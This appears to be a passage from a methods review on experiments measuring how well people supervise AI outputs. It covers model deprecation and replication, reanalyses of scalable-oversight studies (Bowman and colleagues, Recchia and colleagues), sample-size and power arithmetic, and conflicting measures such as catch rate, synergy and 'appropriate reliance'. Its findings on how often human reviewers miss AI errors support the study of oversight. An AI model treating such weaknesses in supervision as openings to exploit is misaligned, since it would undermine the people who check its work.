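Experimenters who plant errors also choose their order, which may matter as much as their content. In the programming study, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that directly followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct function came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for assignment difficulty. Only six people contributed to the lower figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. If it holds, an agent that occasionally fails visibly would keep its supervisor more alert than one that makes only silent errors.

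### When the model changes or disappears

Researchers who use a commercial model can rerun their study only while the provider still offers that model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's full name. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

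OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialized variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews. Safety or legal concerns can shorten these periods. It has scheduled GPT-5, whose dated version is from August 2025, to shut down on December 11, 2026. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

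Both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments used OpenAI models with announced end dates. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced in 2023 that the first experiment's model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, would be accessible only through June 13, 2024. The researchers published their results more than a year after that date. The second experiment used answers from gpt-4-0613, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled for shutdown on October 23, 2026, nine months after the conference where they presented the paper. A laboratory with those recorded answers can still show them to new participants. The first experiment depended on live conversation, so a laboratory repeating it would have to use a different model, and it couldn't tell whether a different result came from the model or from the participants.

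A model can also change without its name changing. In the same 2023 announcement, OpenAI told developers that general names such as "gpt-4" would switch automatically to newer versions on June 27. A research team that used the general name for sessions before and after that date would have tested two AI systems and reported them as one.

Even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. Researchers have commonly reduced this variation by lowering a setting called temperature. Anthropic removed that setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, which rejects any request that includes it.

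### Who knows more: a result and its reanalysis

A study's result can depend on the gap between what the people know and what the model knows. For example, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studies scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors. It uses a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than typical participants but less capable than experts. The participants work with the model, and the researchers use the experts' knowledge only to score the result.

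The experiment had two tasks, both with four-choice questions. One used MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialized knowledge. The other used QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. The five people on each task answered 100 questions while chatting with an internal Anthropic model of 52 billion parameters, and then a different 100 without help. They could reset the conversation to cross-examine the model, and they learned the correct answer after each question.

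Bowman and colleagues dropped one of the five participants from each task. These two had scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model, and seemed unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, but dropping these two removed the people best able to catch its errors. The researchers acknowledge that this makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help is useless.

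| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 written-out attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did much better than either the model or people alone, although the model was unreliable. Bowman and colleagues thought participants had benefited from questioning techniques such as asking for specific facts first or testing each answer choice separately. They also warned that people sometimes accepted confident false claims. When the majority vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

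Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and looked for signs that the questioning had worked. On the exam questions, participants sent more messages when they ended up with a wrong answer (5.6 on average) than with a right one (4.5), and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a second data set, which Bowman's team had collected with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

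A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could raise scores. If participants knew a share k of the exam answers and guessed the others with a one-in-four chance of being right, their unaided score of 57.2% gives k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, so k is about 43%. If they had deferred to the model on the other 57%, and it was right on 57.2% of those, they would have scored 43% + 57% × 57.2%, or about 76%. Their actual score was 75.4%, which they could have reached without ever detecting a flaw in the model's reasoning.

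The close match doesn't prove that they did this, because the calculation assumes the model did equally well on questions people knew and questions they didn't. The message counts could also have another explanation, since hard questions lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers even if the questioning helps.

The strategy can't explain the results of the reading task, because participants had not read the story and so had few answers of their own. The number of messages in that task was unrelated to accuracy. Participants reported asking the model for quotations and searching the text for them, which is a real check on its output.

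When people answer what they know and defer to the model on the rest, they add less as the model improves. With k at 43%, they add 18 percentage points to the accuracy of a model that is right 57% of the time, 11 points at 75%, and 4 points at 90%. The decline is likely to be steeper in practice, because a better model will also get right most of what the participants know. Its remaining errors will then be on questions where they defer, so the catch rate will approach zero.

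### Two experiments with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues designed their experiments so that participants would know few of the answers. In the first experiment, which used a live model, participants scored 55% before the chat, barely better than chance. Afterwards they scored 71%, significantly below the 75% that the model had scored alone. They correctly answered 72 questions that the model had originally got wrong, but missed about 103 of the 576 that it had got right, a false intervention rate of about 18%. The live model may have caused some of these errors by switching from a right answer to a wrong one during the chat.

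Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but the study's planned test found no reliable effect on the overall improvement. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments did help on the questions the model had got wrong.

The second experiment gave participants much better conditions for checking. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions, spread over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read a recorded answer from gpt-4-0613 and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that most, but not all, of the answers were right. The actual number was 36 of 48. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model.

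The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%, so neither did better than accepting every answer. For the 12 wrong answers, experts judged only 39% of the list's suggested questions likely to steer a layperson toward the truth. In the first of two waves of recruitment, people with the list did slightly worse than those without it. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

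Research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes.

A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The ten were not randomly assigned, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people and a model need more than equal ability to do better together. In the 2022 exam task, people and the model each scored 57% alone and 75% together, whereas here they scored 73% and 75% alone and no better together. People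 help when they know things the model gets wrong and form their own judgment. Participants who read the model's answer before starting their research may have lost some of that independence.

The two papers differ in their models, questions and participants, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of relative ability. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusion to the simple methods they tested. More elaborate methods, such as having two models debate in front of a judge, may do better.

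### What a rerun needs

Laboratories can protect a study against the loss of its model by archiving four things:

- All the output that participants saw, in the order they saw it. For a live model, this means every conversation. New participants will ask different questions, so a second laboratory can't replay a conversation, but it can see which errors occurred.
- The full prompts, including any instructions hidden from participants, and the software that passed them to the model. Copies on a company's servers are not enough. OpenAI scheduled its own service for storing reusable prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026.
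- The exact model version, its settings and the dates of the sessions. The longer version of Recchia and colleagues' paper shows how easily this becomes unclear. It names gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 as the model participants talked to, but one passage gives gpt-4-0613 as the model that scored 75% on the questions. If the original answers came from a different model, that could explain some of the 20 cases in which the live model got the question right.
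- A list of errors that records where each one is, what the correct output would be, who verified it and whether it was planted. The list should also confirm which outputs were correct, because the false intervention rate depends on them.

With these records, another laboratory can show the same output to new participants. If participants need to question the AI system, the laboratory also needs the model. Researchers can keep the model available by choosing one with downloadable weights and storing a copy.

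## What small samples can and cannot show

A second laboratory that showed archived output to new participants would still measure a somewhat different catch rate, because it would be testing different people. The fewer people each laboratory tests, the more their results can differ by chance. The programming study had 36 participants, which is fairly ordinary in research on how people use computers.

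### How many people studies test

*Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) examined every paper published in 2014 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The papers contained 606 user studies, of which 560 gave a sample size. The median was 18 participants, the most common number was 12, and 70% of the studies had fewer than 30. These figures include interviews and other work that doesn't depend on statistics.

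Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, looked only at CHI papers from 2019 to 2023 that used statistical tests. The median sample was 50 participants in between-groups designs, where different people try each version of a system, and 28.5 in within-groups designs, where everyone tries every version. The between-groups median was 244 in security and privacy but 32 in virtual reality, where special equipment limits how many people a laboratory can test.

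Sample sizes in human-robot interaction research are similar. *Crisis Ahead?* (Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, 2022) examined nine meta-analyses in the field and quoted four median sample sizes, of 21, 22, 29 and 37 participants. Studies of AI explanations tend to be larger, partly because many recruit online. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 of these studies and found an average of 95 participants, and 81 had fewer than 100.

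Researchers rarely explain how they chose their sample size. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, found no justification in 88% of 220 papers, and 68% of the papers drew conclusions about "people" or "users" in general. Among the quantitative papers, those that generalized this broadly did not have significantly larger samples than the rest, though they did when Peters and Carman excluded papers that had not been peer-reviewed.

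### The arithmetic of comparing two groups

Suppose the true catch rate is 60% with an old approval screen and 80% with a new one, and a laboratory wants to test whether the new screen improves the rate. Each participant sees one error on one of the two screens. By convention, the laboratory calls a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The study's power is the probability that it will find a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%.

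The number of people needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 60% and 80%, the two terms in the brackets are 1.27 and 0.53. The square of their sum is 3.25, and dividing by 0.2² gives 81.2, so the laboratory needs 82 people per group, or 164 in total.

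With 18 people per group, the observed gap must reach about 30 percentage points to be significant. The true gap is 20 points, and chance typically moves the observed gap up or down by about 15 points, so it reaches 30 in only about 25% of studies. In the other 75%, the laboratory would find no significant benefit from a screen that halves the number of missed errors.

With 18 people per group, every significant result overstates the true gap of 20 points, because an observed gap of exactly 20 points is too small to be significant. The table shows how this changes with sample size.

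| People per group | Power | Smallest significant gap | Average gap among significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18% | 37 points | 47 points |
| 18 | 25% | 30 points | 39 points |
| 25 | 33% | 25 points | 34 points |
| 50 | 59% | 18 points | 26 points |
| 82 | 80% | 14 points | 22 points |

If journals published only significant results, readers of studies with 18 people per group would think the new screen was about twice as effective as it is. A laboratory that used the published difference to choose the sample size for a follow-up would recruit too few people.

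Ortloff and colleagues found that, as expected, published papers with larger samples reported smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.29 for between-groups designs and −0.24 for within-groups designs. Good planning may explain some of this, since researchers who expect a large effect need fewer people. But planning can't explain much of it if researchers seldom calculate the sample size they need, and Ortloff and colleagues cite a count that found a power analysis in only 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI.

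*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update, found that smaller experiments on people working with generative AI report larger gains than larger ones do. A separate test estimated that no studies were missing from the published record, but Vaccaro and colleagues say this doesn't rule out a bias.

Small samples also make it hard to show that two designs are equally good. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, 12 people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each of two displays. Even if all 48 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −28 to +28 percentage points, so the new display could have been much better or much worse than the old one.

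Some recent studies of people supervising or relying on AI calculated their sample size in advance. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants monitored a drone and chose an action when it got into difficulty. The researchers calculated that they needed 271 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, recruited 280 online and kept 274. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) compared four conditions and needed 230 people for 80% power. The researchers recruited 324 to allow for exclusions and kept 234.

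Both calculations assumed a medium-sized effect, a common default. Leichtmann and colleagues argue that effects in human-robot interaction are mostly small to moderate, and that researchers without good prior information should expect small ones. If a calculation assumes a larger effect than the real one, the resulting sample will be too small.

### Several trials from one person

Experimenters can collect more data without recruiting more people by giving each participant several errors to catch. The programming study did this, and its participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. If the 71 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 29% to 51%.

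Trials by the same person are usually not independent. A careful or skilled participant tends to do well on all of them, so the second trial partly repeats what the first one showed. If each person caught either everything or nothing, 20 trials per person would provide no more information than one.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ between two trials by the same person. If each person completes m trials, the total is worth as much as this number of independent trials:

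effective trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose 12 people each judge 20 wrong outputs and ρ is 0.2. The 240 trials then provide only as much information as 240 / 4.8 = 50 independent trials. For a catch rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, instead of the 6 that 240 independent trials would give. Giving each person more trials would add little, because even an unlimited number from these 12 people would provide no more information than 12 / 0.2 = 60 independent trials.

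In the programming study, the correlation between a participant's two trials is small. Dissanayake and colleagues report that 16 participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. The totals imply that 6 caught both and 13 missed both, while one person had only one usable result, a miss. If the two trials had been unrelated, about 17 people would have caught exactly one, 6 both and 13 neither, close to the actual counts. The interval of 29% to 51% therefore needs little widening to allow for the correlation.

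The participants may still have differed in skill. They received feedback between the two trials, and the assignments differed in difficulty. Both make it more likely that a person catches one defect and misses the other, which can hide differences in skill.

### Rare failures

Safety often depends on failures that are too rare to appear in a small study. Suppose a supervisor catches all 20 errors in a test. If the true miss rate were 14%, the chance of this result would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the perfect score rules out miss rates above about 14%, but not a miss rate of 10%.

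To show that the miss rate is below a limit p, the supervisor needs enough consecutive catches that a miss rate of p would produce such a run at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a study needs 299 trials without a miss. Dividing 3 by the maximum miss rate approximates this number, giving 300 in this case. If there is one miss, the study needs 473 trials.

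A good supervisor can easily fail this test. Someone with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 errors. At a true miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

Only wrong outputs count as trials when a study measures a supervisor's catch rate. With a base rate of 5%, a supervisor has to review about 5,980 outputs to encounter 299 errors, which takes about 100 hours at one minute each. Experimenters can save time by planting more errors, but as the earlier base-rate calculations showed, this would probably make the supervisor more suspicious and raise the catch rate. The resulting estimate would be precise, but it would apply to a higher error rate than supervisors face in practice.

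The 299 trials must also be independent. If one person completes them all, they measure that person's miss rate but provide little evidence about other supervisors. Ten people with 30 trials each are better, but if one of them is careless, most of the risk comes from that person, and another sample of ten might not include anyone similar.

Comparing two low miss rates takes even more data. A laboratory would need about 2,300 independent errors for each design to tell a miss rate of 2% from one of 1% with 80% power. A study with a few dozen participants can't show which of two good safeguards fails less often.

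### The test items are a sample too

Researchers usually want to know how well people catch a certain kind of error, not just the few examples in the study. Those examples are a sample of the errors the researchers could have used, just as the participants are a sample of the people they could have recruited, and adding participants doesn't make the sample of errors any larger.

If a study uses k items and n people, the uncertainty in its average catch rate has roughly this form:

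variance = (variation between items) / k + (variation between people) / n + (remaining noise) / (number of trials)

More people shrink the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged.

In the programming study, catch rates for the six assignments ranged from 8% to 75%. The 95% interval for the average catch rate is 29% to 51% for these six assignments alone, but it more than doubles in width, to about 15% to 64%, if they are treated as a random sample of similar assignments. Some of the variation between assignments is chance, because only 11 or 12 people attempted each one with a silent defect. But even with thousands of participants, the interval would narrow only to an estimated 20% to 59%.

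Both calculations are rough, because six assignments say little about how much assignments vary in general.

Dissanayake and colleagues controlled for which assignment people did in their main comparisons of the two rounds. This kept an easy assignment from making one round look better, but it corrected only for differences among the six assignments in the study and didn't show how people would do on a seventh.

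A better design would give each participant a different selection from a large pool of errors. With 36 participants and two silent defects each, the researchers could have used 72 different defects. They would have learned much more about silent defects in general, though almost nothing about any single one. Writing and checking 72 assignments takes far more work than six, which helps explain why researchers seldom do it.

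### Students, crowdworkers and professionals

A large sample of people unlike a system's intended users gives a precise result that may not apply to those users. Researchers often recruit students, who are nearby, or crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. In Caine's audit, 19% of the studies that reported whether their participants were students tested only students. Peters and Carman found that 69% of the papers on AI explanations were aimed only at lay users and 6% only at experts in the field where the AI system would operate, such as doctors or lawyers.

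The mix of skill levels can change the result considerably. Most participants in the programming study rated themselves intermediate, so the overall catch rate was close to that group's rate. If the study had recruited 23 beginners and 6 intermediate programmers instead of the reverse, with the same catch rate at each skill level, the overall rate would have been 28% instead of 39%. Two laboratories could get results this far apart even if both accurately described their participants as "people who know Python".

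Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments and found that crowdworkers seem to benefit less from AI help than other participants. This doesn't show that the type of participant caused the difference, because experiments with crowdworkers may also use shorter tasks or different AI systems. The researchers also examined many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons.

Motivation may be part of the explanation. The crowdworkers in *To Err Is AI!* received £3.80 for about half an hour of work, plus £0.05 for each correct decision, or £1 if they got all 20 right. A professional who approves a harmful action may lose their job or injure someone.

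Researchers can adapt the task to participants without special knowledge. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, describe studies in which people recommend medicine for aliens or estimate the number of jellybeans in a picture. No participant knows anything about treating aliens, so differences in prior knowledge don't affect the comparison. Lai and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real applications. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly concludes that studies with crowdworkers can show how people use AI advice in general, but recommends also testing people who make such decisions in the relevant field.

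Whether participants' background matters depends on what the study measures. Rare targets affect novices and professionals in much the same way, so a student sample may be adequate for showing that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It would be a poor basis for estimating how many tumors radiologists miss, because that also depends on how well radiologists recognize tumors.

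Readers can make this judgment only if researchers describe their participants. Of the 152 papers on lay users that Peters and Carman examined, 70% gave no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background, so some of these "lay users" may have been programmers.

### What small studies are good for

Caine argues against rejecting a study simply because its sample is "too small". No particular sample size makes a study valid. The number of participants needed depends on the claim, and each additional participant adds somewhat less than the one before.

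Small studies are good at finding common design faults. If a confusing button misleads 30% of users, a test with five people has an 83% chance of showing the problem at least once, and a test with 12 has a 99% chance. A fault that affects 5% of users has only a 46% chance of appearing among 12 people. The pilot for the programming study had only six participants, but their feedback led Dissanayake and colleagues to change the interface and the tasks before the main study.

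Researchers can also use small groups to work out what a supervisor needs. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), 12 people with grading experience met in four groups to discuss overseeing an AI system that grades exams. They described how they approached the task and made paper mock-ups of a suitable screen. Their proposals can be useful, but they don't show how many grading errors such a screen would prevent.

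A small study can establish that something happens at all. A few cases from the programming study would have been enough to show that a confident reviewer can approve faulty code. The study gives much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

Very large effects don't need large samples either. By the formula above, a laboratory needs only about 10 people per group to distinguish a catch rate of 20% from one of 80%. The same sample can be large enough for one question and too small for another. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) estimated that experiments with 25 people would clearly confirm one of its hypotheses only 41% of the time. For participants' ratings of efficiency in the harder condition of a follow-up experiment, the figure was 90%. The paper based these estimates on its own results, so they are too high if those results were exaggerated.

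Within-groups designs need fewer participants because they compare each person's results under two conditions, so stable differences between people cancel out. In the approval-screen example, two separate groups required 164 people in total. If each person instead judged one error on each screen, about 84 people would be enough even if their two results were uncorrelated, and about 46 if the correlation were 0.5.

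*Bloom* (2025), a study of using language models to help people change their behavior, shows the same advantage. With 54 participants, it had 80% power to detect an average within-person change of 0.39 standard deviations. A difference between two equal groups would have had to be twice as large, 0.78, to be detected with the same power.

Even within-groups experiments can have too few participants. Caine says that a sample of 17, the average for those run in person, gives 49% power to detect a large effect. The standard calculation gives 49% for a difference of half a standard deviation, conventionally called medium. For a large difference, 0.8 standard deviations, it gives about 87%.

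The first condition can also affect the second, as practice did in the take-over experiments. Researchers can have half the participants start with each condition, so that practice helps both equally. This doesn't work if one condition affects later behavior more than the other does, as when a screen that exposes an error makes people suspicious for the rest of the session.

A comparison of the same people before and after they receive an AI tool is weaker still, because they might have improved without it. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) used this design because its classes were too small to divide into two groups. The researchers ran the study twice and relied on trends that appeared both times. Repeating the study makes a chance result less likely, but anything that affected both classes, such as ordinary learning during the course, would still look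 like an effect of the AI.

For some jobs, few qualified people exist or have time to take part in a study. Caine gives astronauts and surgeons as examples, and recommends that researchers report both the sample size indicated by a power analysis and the one they could reach, and explain the difference. A study of eight surgeons may be the best available evidence on how surgeons supervise a new system. If the researchers publish each surgeon's results on each case, others can combine them with results from surgeons elsewhere.

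## Why different measures give different verdicts

Researchers can combine results from different laboratories only if the laboratories measured the same thing. Lai and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers on people making decisions with AI and found no common set of measures. Some researchers measured how good the decisions were, while others measured how fast people made them or what people thought of the AI system. Researchers measured trust with a single question, a longer scale, separate questions about the system's ability and integrity, or a count of how often people followed its advice. Many wrote their own questionnaires and didn't publish them, so other laboratories couldn't ask the same questions.

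The table lists the measures that matter most for safety.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can show about safety | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of final outputs that are right | Whether review reduces the number of mistakes | How serious the remaining mistakes are |
| Catch rate | Share of wrong outputs the person detects and acts on | How many of the AI system's errors get through | Correct outputs the person rejects |
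| False intervention rate | Share of correct outputs the person wrongly rejects or overrides | How much harm or delay the supervision causes | Errors that get through |
| Agreement | Share of outputs the person accepts | Whether the person ever intervenes | Whether the accepted outputs were right |
| Switching, a common measure of reliance | How often a person who disagreed at first adopts the AI's answer | How strongly the AI influences the person | Whether the change was for the better |
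| Trust questionnaire | The person's stated attitude to the AI | Whether people are likely to reject or welcome the system | What they do with a particular output |
| Workload questionnaire | The effort or strain the person reports | Whether the person could keep up the work | How well the person checks |
| Response time | Time until the person decides or intervenes | Whether the person can act before harm occurs | Whether the action is right |

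Behavior is often easier to record than attitudes. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide for researchers, points out that acceptance, intervention and response times are usually part of the task already, so experimenters can record them with little disruption.

Speed and ease are poor guides to safety on their own. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers took longer with the fuller approval screen but caught more of the harmful requests. A low workload score may reflect a clear screen or a person who has stopped checking.

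### One review, opposite verdicts

Suppose an AI system copies 100 handwritten prescriptions into a pharmacy's computer and gets 10 of them wrong. A pharmacist reviews all 100 and corrects 6 of the errors, but she also sends 9 correct entries back to the doctor with needless queries. That leaves 90 + 6 − 9 = 87 entries handled correctly. Accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, so by that measure the pharmacy would do better without her review.

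But accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a missed error has a weight of 20, because a patient gets the wrong medicine, and a needless query has a weight of 1. Without review, the weighted total is 10 × 20 = 200. With review, it is 4 × 20 + 9 × 1 = 89, less than half as much.

The figure of 20 is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. The pharmacist prevents 6 errors and adds 9 needless queries, so before counting her time, her review is a net benefit whenever a missed error is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless query. She saves 111 units over 100 prescriptions, so the review is worthwhile only if the time she spends checking one prescription is worth less than 1.11 units.

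A more reluctant colleague, pharmacist B, reviews the same 100 entries. He corrects only 2 errors and spoils only 1 correct entry.

| | No review | Pharmacist A | Pharmacist B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| False intervention rate | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 85% | 97% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Total cost | 200 | 89 | 161 |

Pharmacist B is more accurate than Pharmacist A, but his review leaves the pharmacy with almost twice the cost. Both are about equally good at telling errors from correct cases (d′ is about 1.5), so they differ mainly in how readily they intervene.

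Agreement is the least informative figure in the table because reviewers with the same agreement can differ widely in accuracy. Pharmacist A agrees with the AI system on 85 entries. A reviewer who changed all 10 wrong entries and 5 correct ones would also agree on 85, with an accuracy of 95%. A reviewer who changed 15 correct entries and no wrong ones would agree on 85 too, but with an accuracy of 75%.

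Researchers also compare the joint performance of a person and an AI system with the performance of each alone. Augmentation is the gain of the two together over the person alone. Synergy is their gain over whichever of the two does better alone. Suppose pharmacist A handles 80 of the 100 prescriptions correctly when she copies them herself, the AI alone handles 90, and the two together handle 87. Augmentation is then 87 − 80 = 7 percentage points, and synergy is 87 − 90 = −3 points. From the same data, one research team could report that AI makes pharmacists more accurate, and another that pharmacists make the AI less accurate.

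Weighting mistakes differently can reverse the sign of synergy. Suppose that 5 of the 20 mistakes she makes alone are wrong medicines and 15 are needless queries, for a weighted total of 5 × 20 + 15 = 115. The AI system's total is 200, so she does better alone than it does. Together their total is 89, which is 26 lower than hers alone, so synergy is positive.

Augmentation matters most to a pharmacy that is deciding whether to introduce the AI system. A pharmacy that already uses the system and wants to know whether supervision makes it safer should compare the person-AI team with the AI alone. In this example, supervision lowers accuracy by 3 points and reduces cost by 111 units.

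Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is closer to the cost calculation than to accuracy. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: the person can take over when the system fails, detect and override its errors, or reach synergy with it. Pharmacist A detects errors, but whether she reaches synergy depends on whether researchers count mistakes or costs.

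### What makes a decision a bad one

Researchers often go beyond counting errors and conclude that participants were biased or relied too much on the AI. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that such a conclusion requires a standard for what participants should have done. They derive one from statistical decision theory, in which a decision problem has these parts:

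- The state is the fact the person is uncertain about, such as whether a prescription entry is wrong.
- The signal is the information the person sees, such as the handwriting, the AI's entry and its stated confidence. To interpret it, the person also needs to know how signals relate to states, which usually includes knowing how common errors are.
- The actions are the available choices, such as approving the entry or querying it.
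- The scoring rule assigns a score to each combination of action and state.

The best decision is the action *a* with the highest expected score, given the signal:

expected score of *a* = sum over all states of P(state | signal) × score(*a*, state)

Suppose the signal implies a 20% chance that an entry is wrong. With the pharmacy's costs, approving it costs 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average and querying it costs 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the pharmacist should query it. If researchers only count mistakes, approving leads to 0.2 mistakes on average and querying to 0.8, so she should approve it. She should query any entry with more than about a 5% chance of being wrong under the pharmacy's costs, but only those above 50% under simple accuracy. If researchers don't tell participants which rule applies, two people with the same suspicion can make opposite choices, and each can be correct under the rule they assumed.

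This standard judges a decision by the information available at the time. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast, which may have been the best decision even if it doesn't rain. Similarly, a supervisor who misses most errors may be making the best use of weak evidence, as in the earlier base-rate example.

To see how many experiments meet this standard, Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies from Lai and colleagues' survey, all published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer and some uncertainty about it, and all 39 reported flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of these 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, seven in every condition and three only in some. Another 25 gave too little, and the remaining four didn't describe their instructions well enough to tell.

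Only 7 of the 39 studies consistently paid participants by the rule the researchers later used to judge them, and at least 14 paid a flat fee. Even payment for accuracy may give people little reason to check the AI's outputs. If each correct decision earns 5 pence and the AI is right 90% of the time, a participant who checks every output perfectly earns on average only half a penny more per output than one who accepts everything.

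Some researchers gave participants enough information, but it was inaccurate. Most often, they told participants how accurate the AI had been on earlier test data, then showed them examples on which its accuracy was different. Cabrera and colleagues also overstated the AI system's accuracy to participants in their three-task comparison.

With a well-defined problem, researchers can start to look for the reason a person did worse than possible. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four kinds of loss:

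- Prior loss: the pharmacist starts with a wrong idea of how common errors are.
- Receiver loss: she overlooks a clue in the handwriting.
- Updating loss: she sees the clue but doesn't become suspicious enough.
- Optimization loss: she thinks the entry is probably wrong but approves it anyway, perhaps because she is tired.

Each of these losses may need a different remedy. A clearer screen may help a pharmacist who overlooks clues, but not one who misjudges how common errors are. Misunderstanding the task can also contribute to any of the losses.

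Hullman and colleagues use the rational agent only as a yardstick. People are not rational agents and may never reach the best decision, but researchers have to define that decision to measure how far people fall short of it. Researchers who reject this standard should justify another with equal rigor.

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers should give participants a clear goal, even though people at work have their own goals and knowledge. When the goal is vague, they say, participants guess what the researchers want instead of bringing their real goals, and their guesses differ. If participants' own knowledge matters, researchers can ask for their judgment before showing the AI's answer, and then treat that judgment as part of the available information.

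The audit doesn't invalidate the results of the other 29 studies. If researchers randomly assign people to two screens and one group catches more errors, they can conclude that the screen caused the difference, but not that the other group decided badly. Similarly, a catch rate of 39% can accurately describe what happened in an experiment without being evidence of carelessness.

Meeting the standard can also make a safety study less realistic. A supervisor at work seldom knows how often the AI system is wrong, and telling participants this error rate can change how many errors they catch. Stating the rate lets researchers test whether people use their information well. A study that withholds it may be closer to real supervision, but a low catch rate will be harder to explain.

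### Three meanings of "appropriate reliance"

Many researchers call good use of an AI system "appropriate reliance". In their review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured it by what people did, and three different definitions of the term.

Ten studies took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, in which people should follow the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. For a supervisor who approves or corrects outputs, the over-reliance rate is 100% minus the catch rate, and the under-reliance rate is the false intervention rate.

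Another ten studies took the appropriateness view. People answer before they see the AI's advice and again after, and only cases where either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both, are counted. When the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to its answer. When the person was right, relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their own answer.

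The other two studies took the dominance view, which asks whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. The same behavior can get very different labels under the three views:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
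| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

A person who corrects a mistake thanks to the AI therefore shows "appropriate reliance" in one study and "over-reliance" in another.

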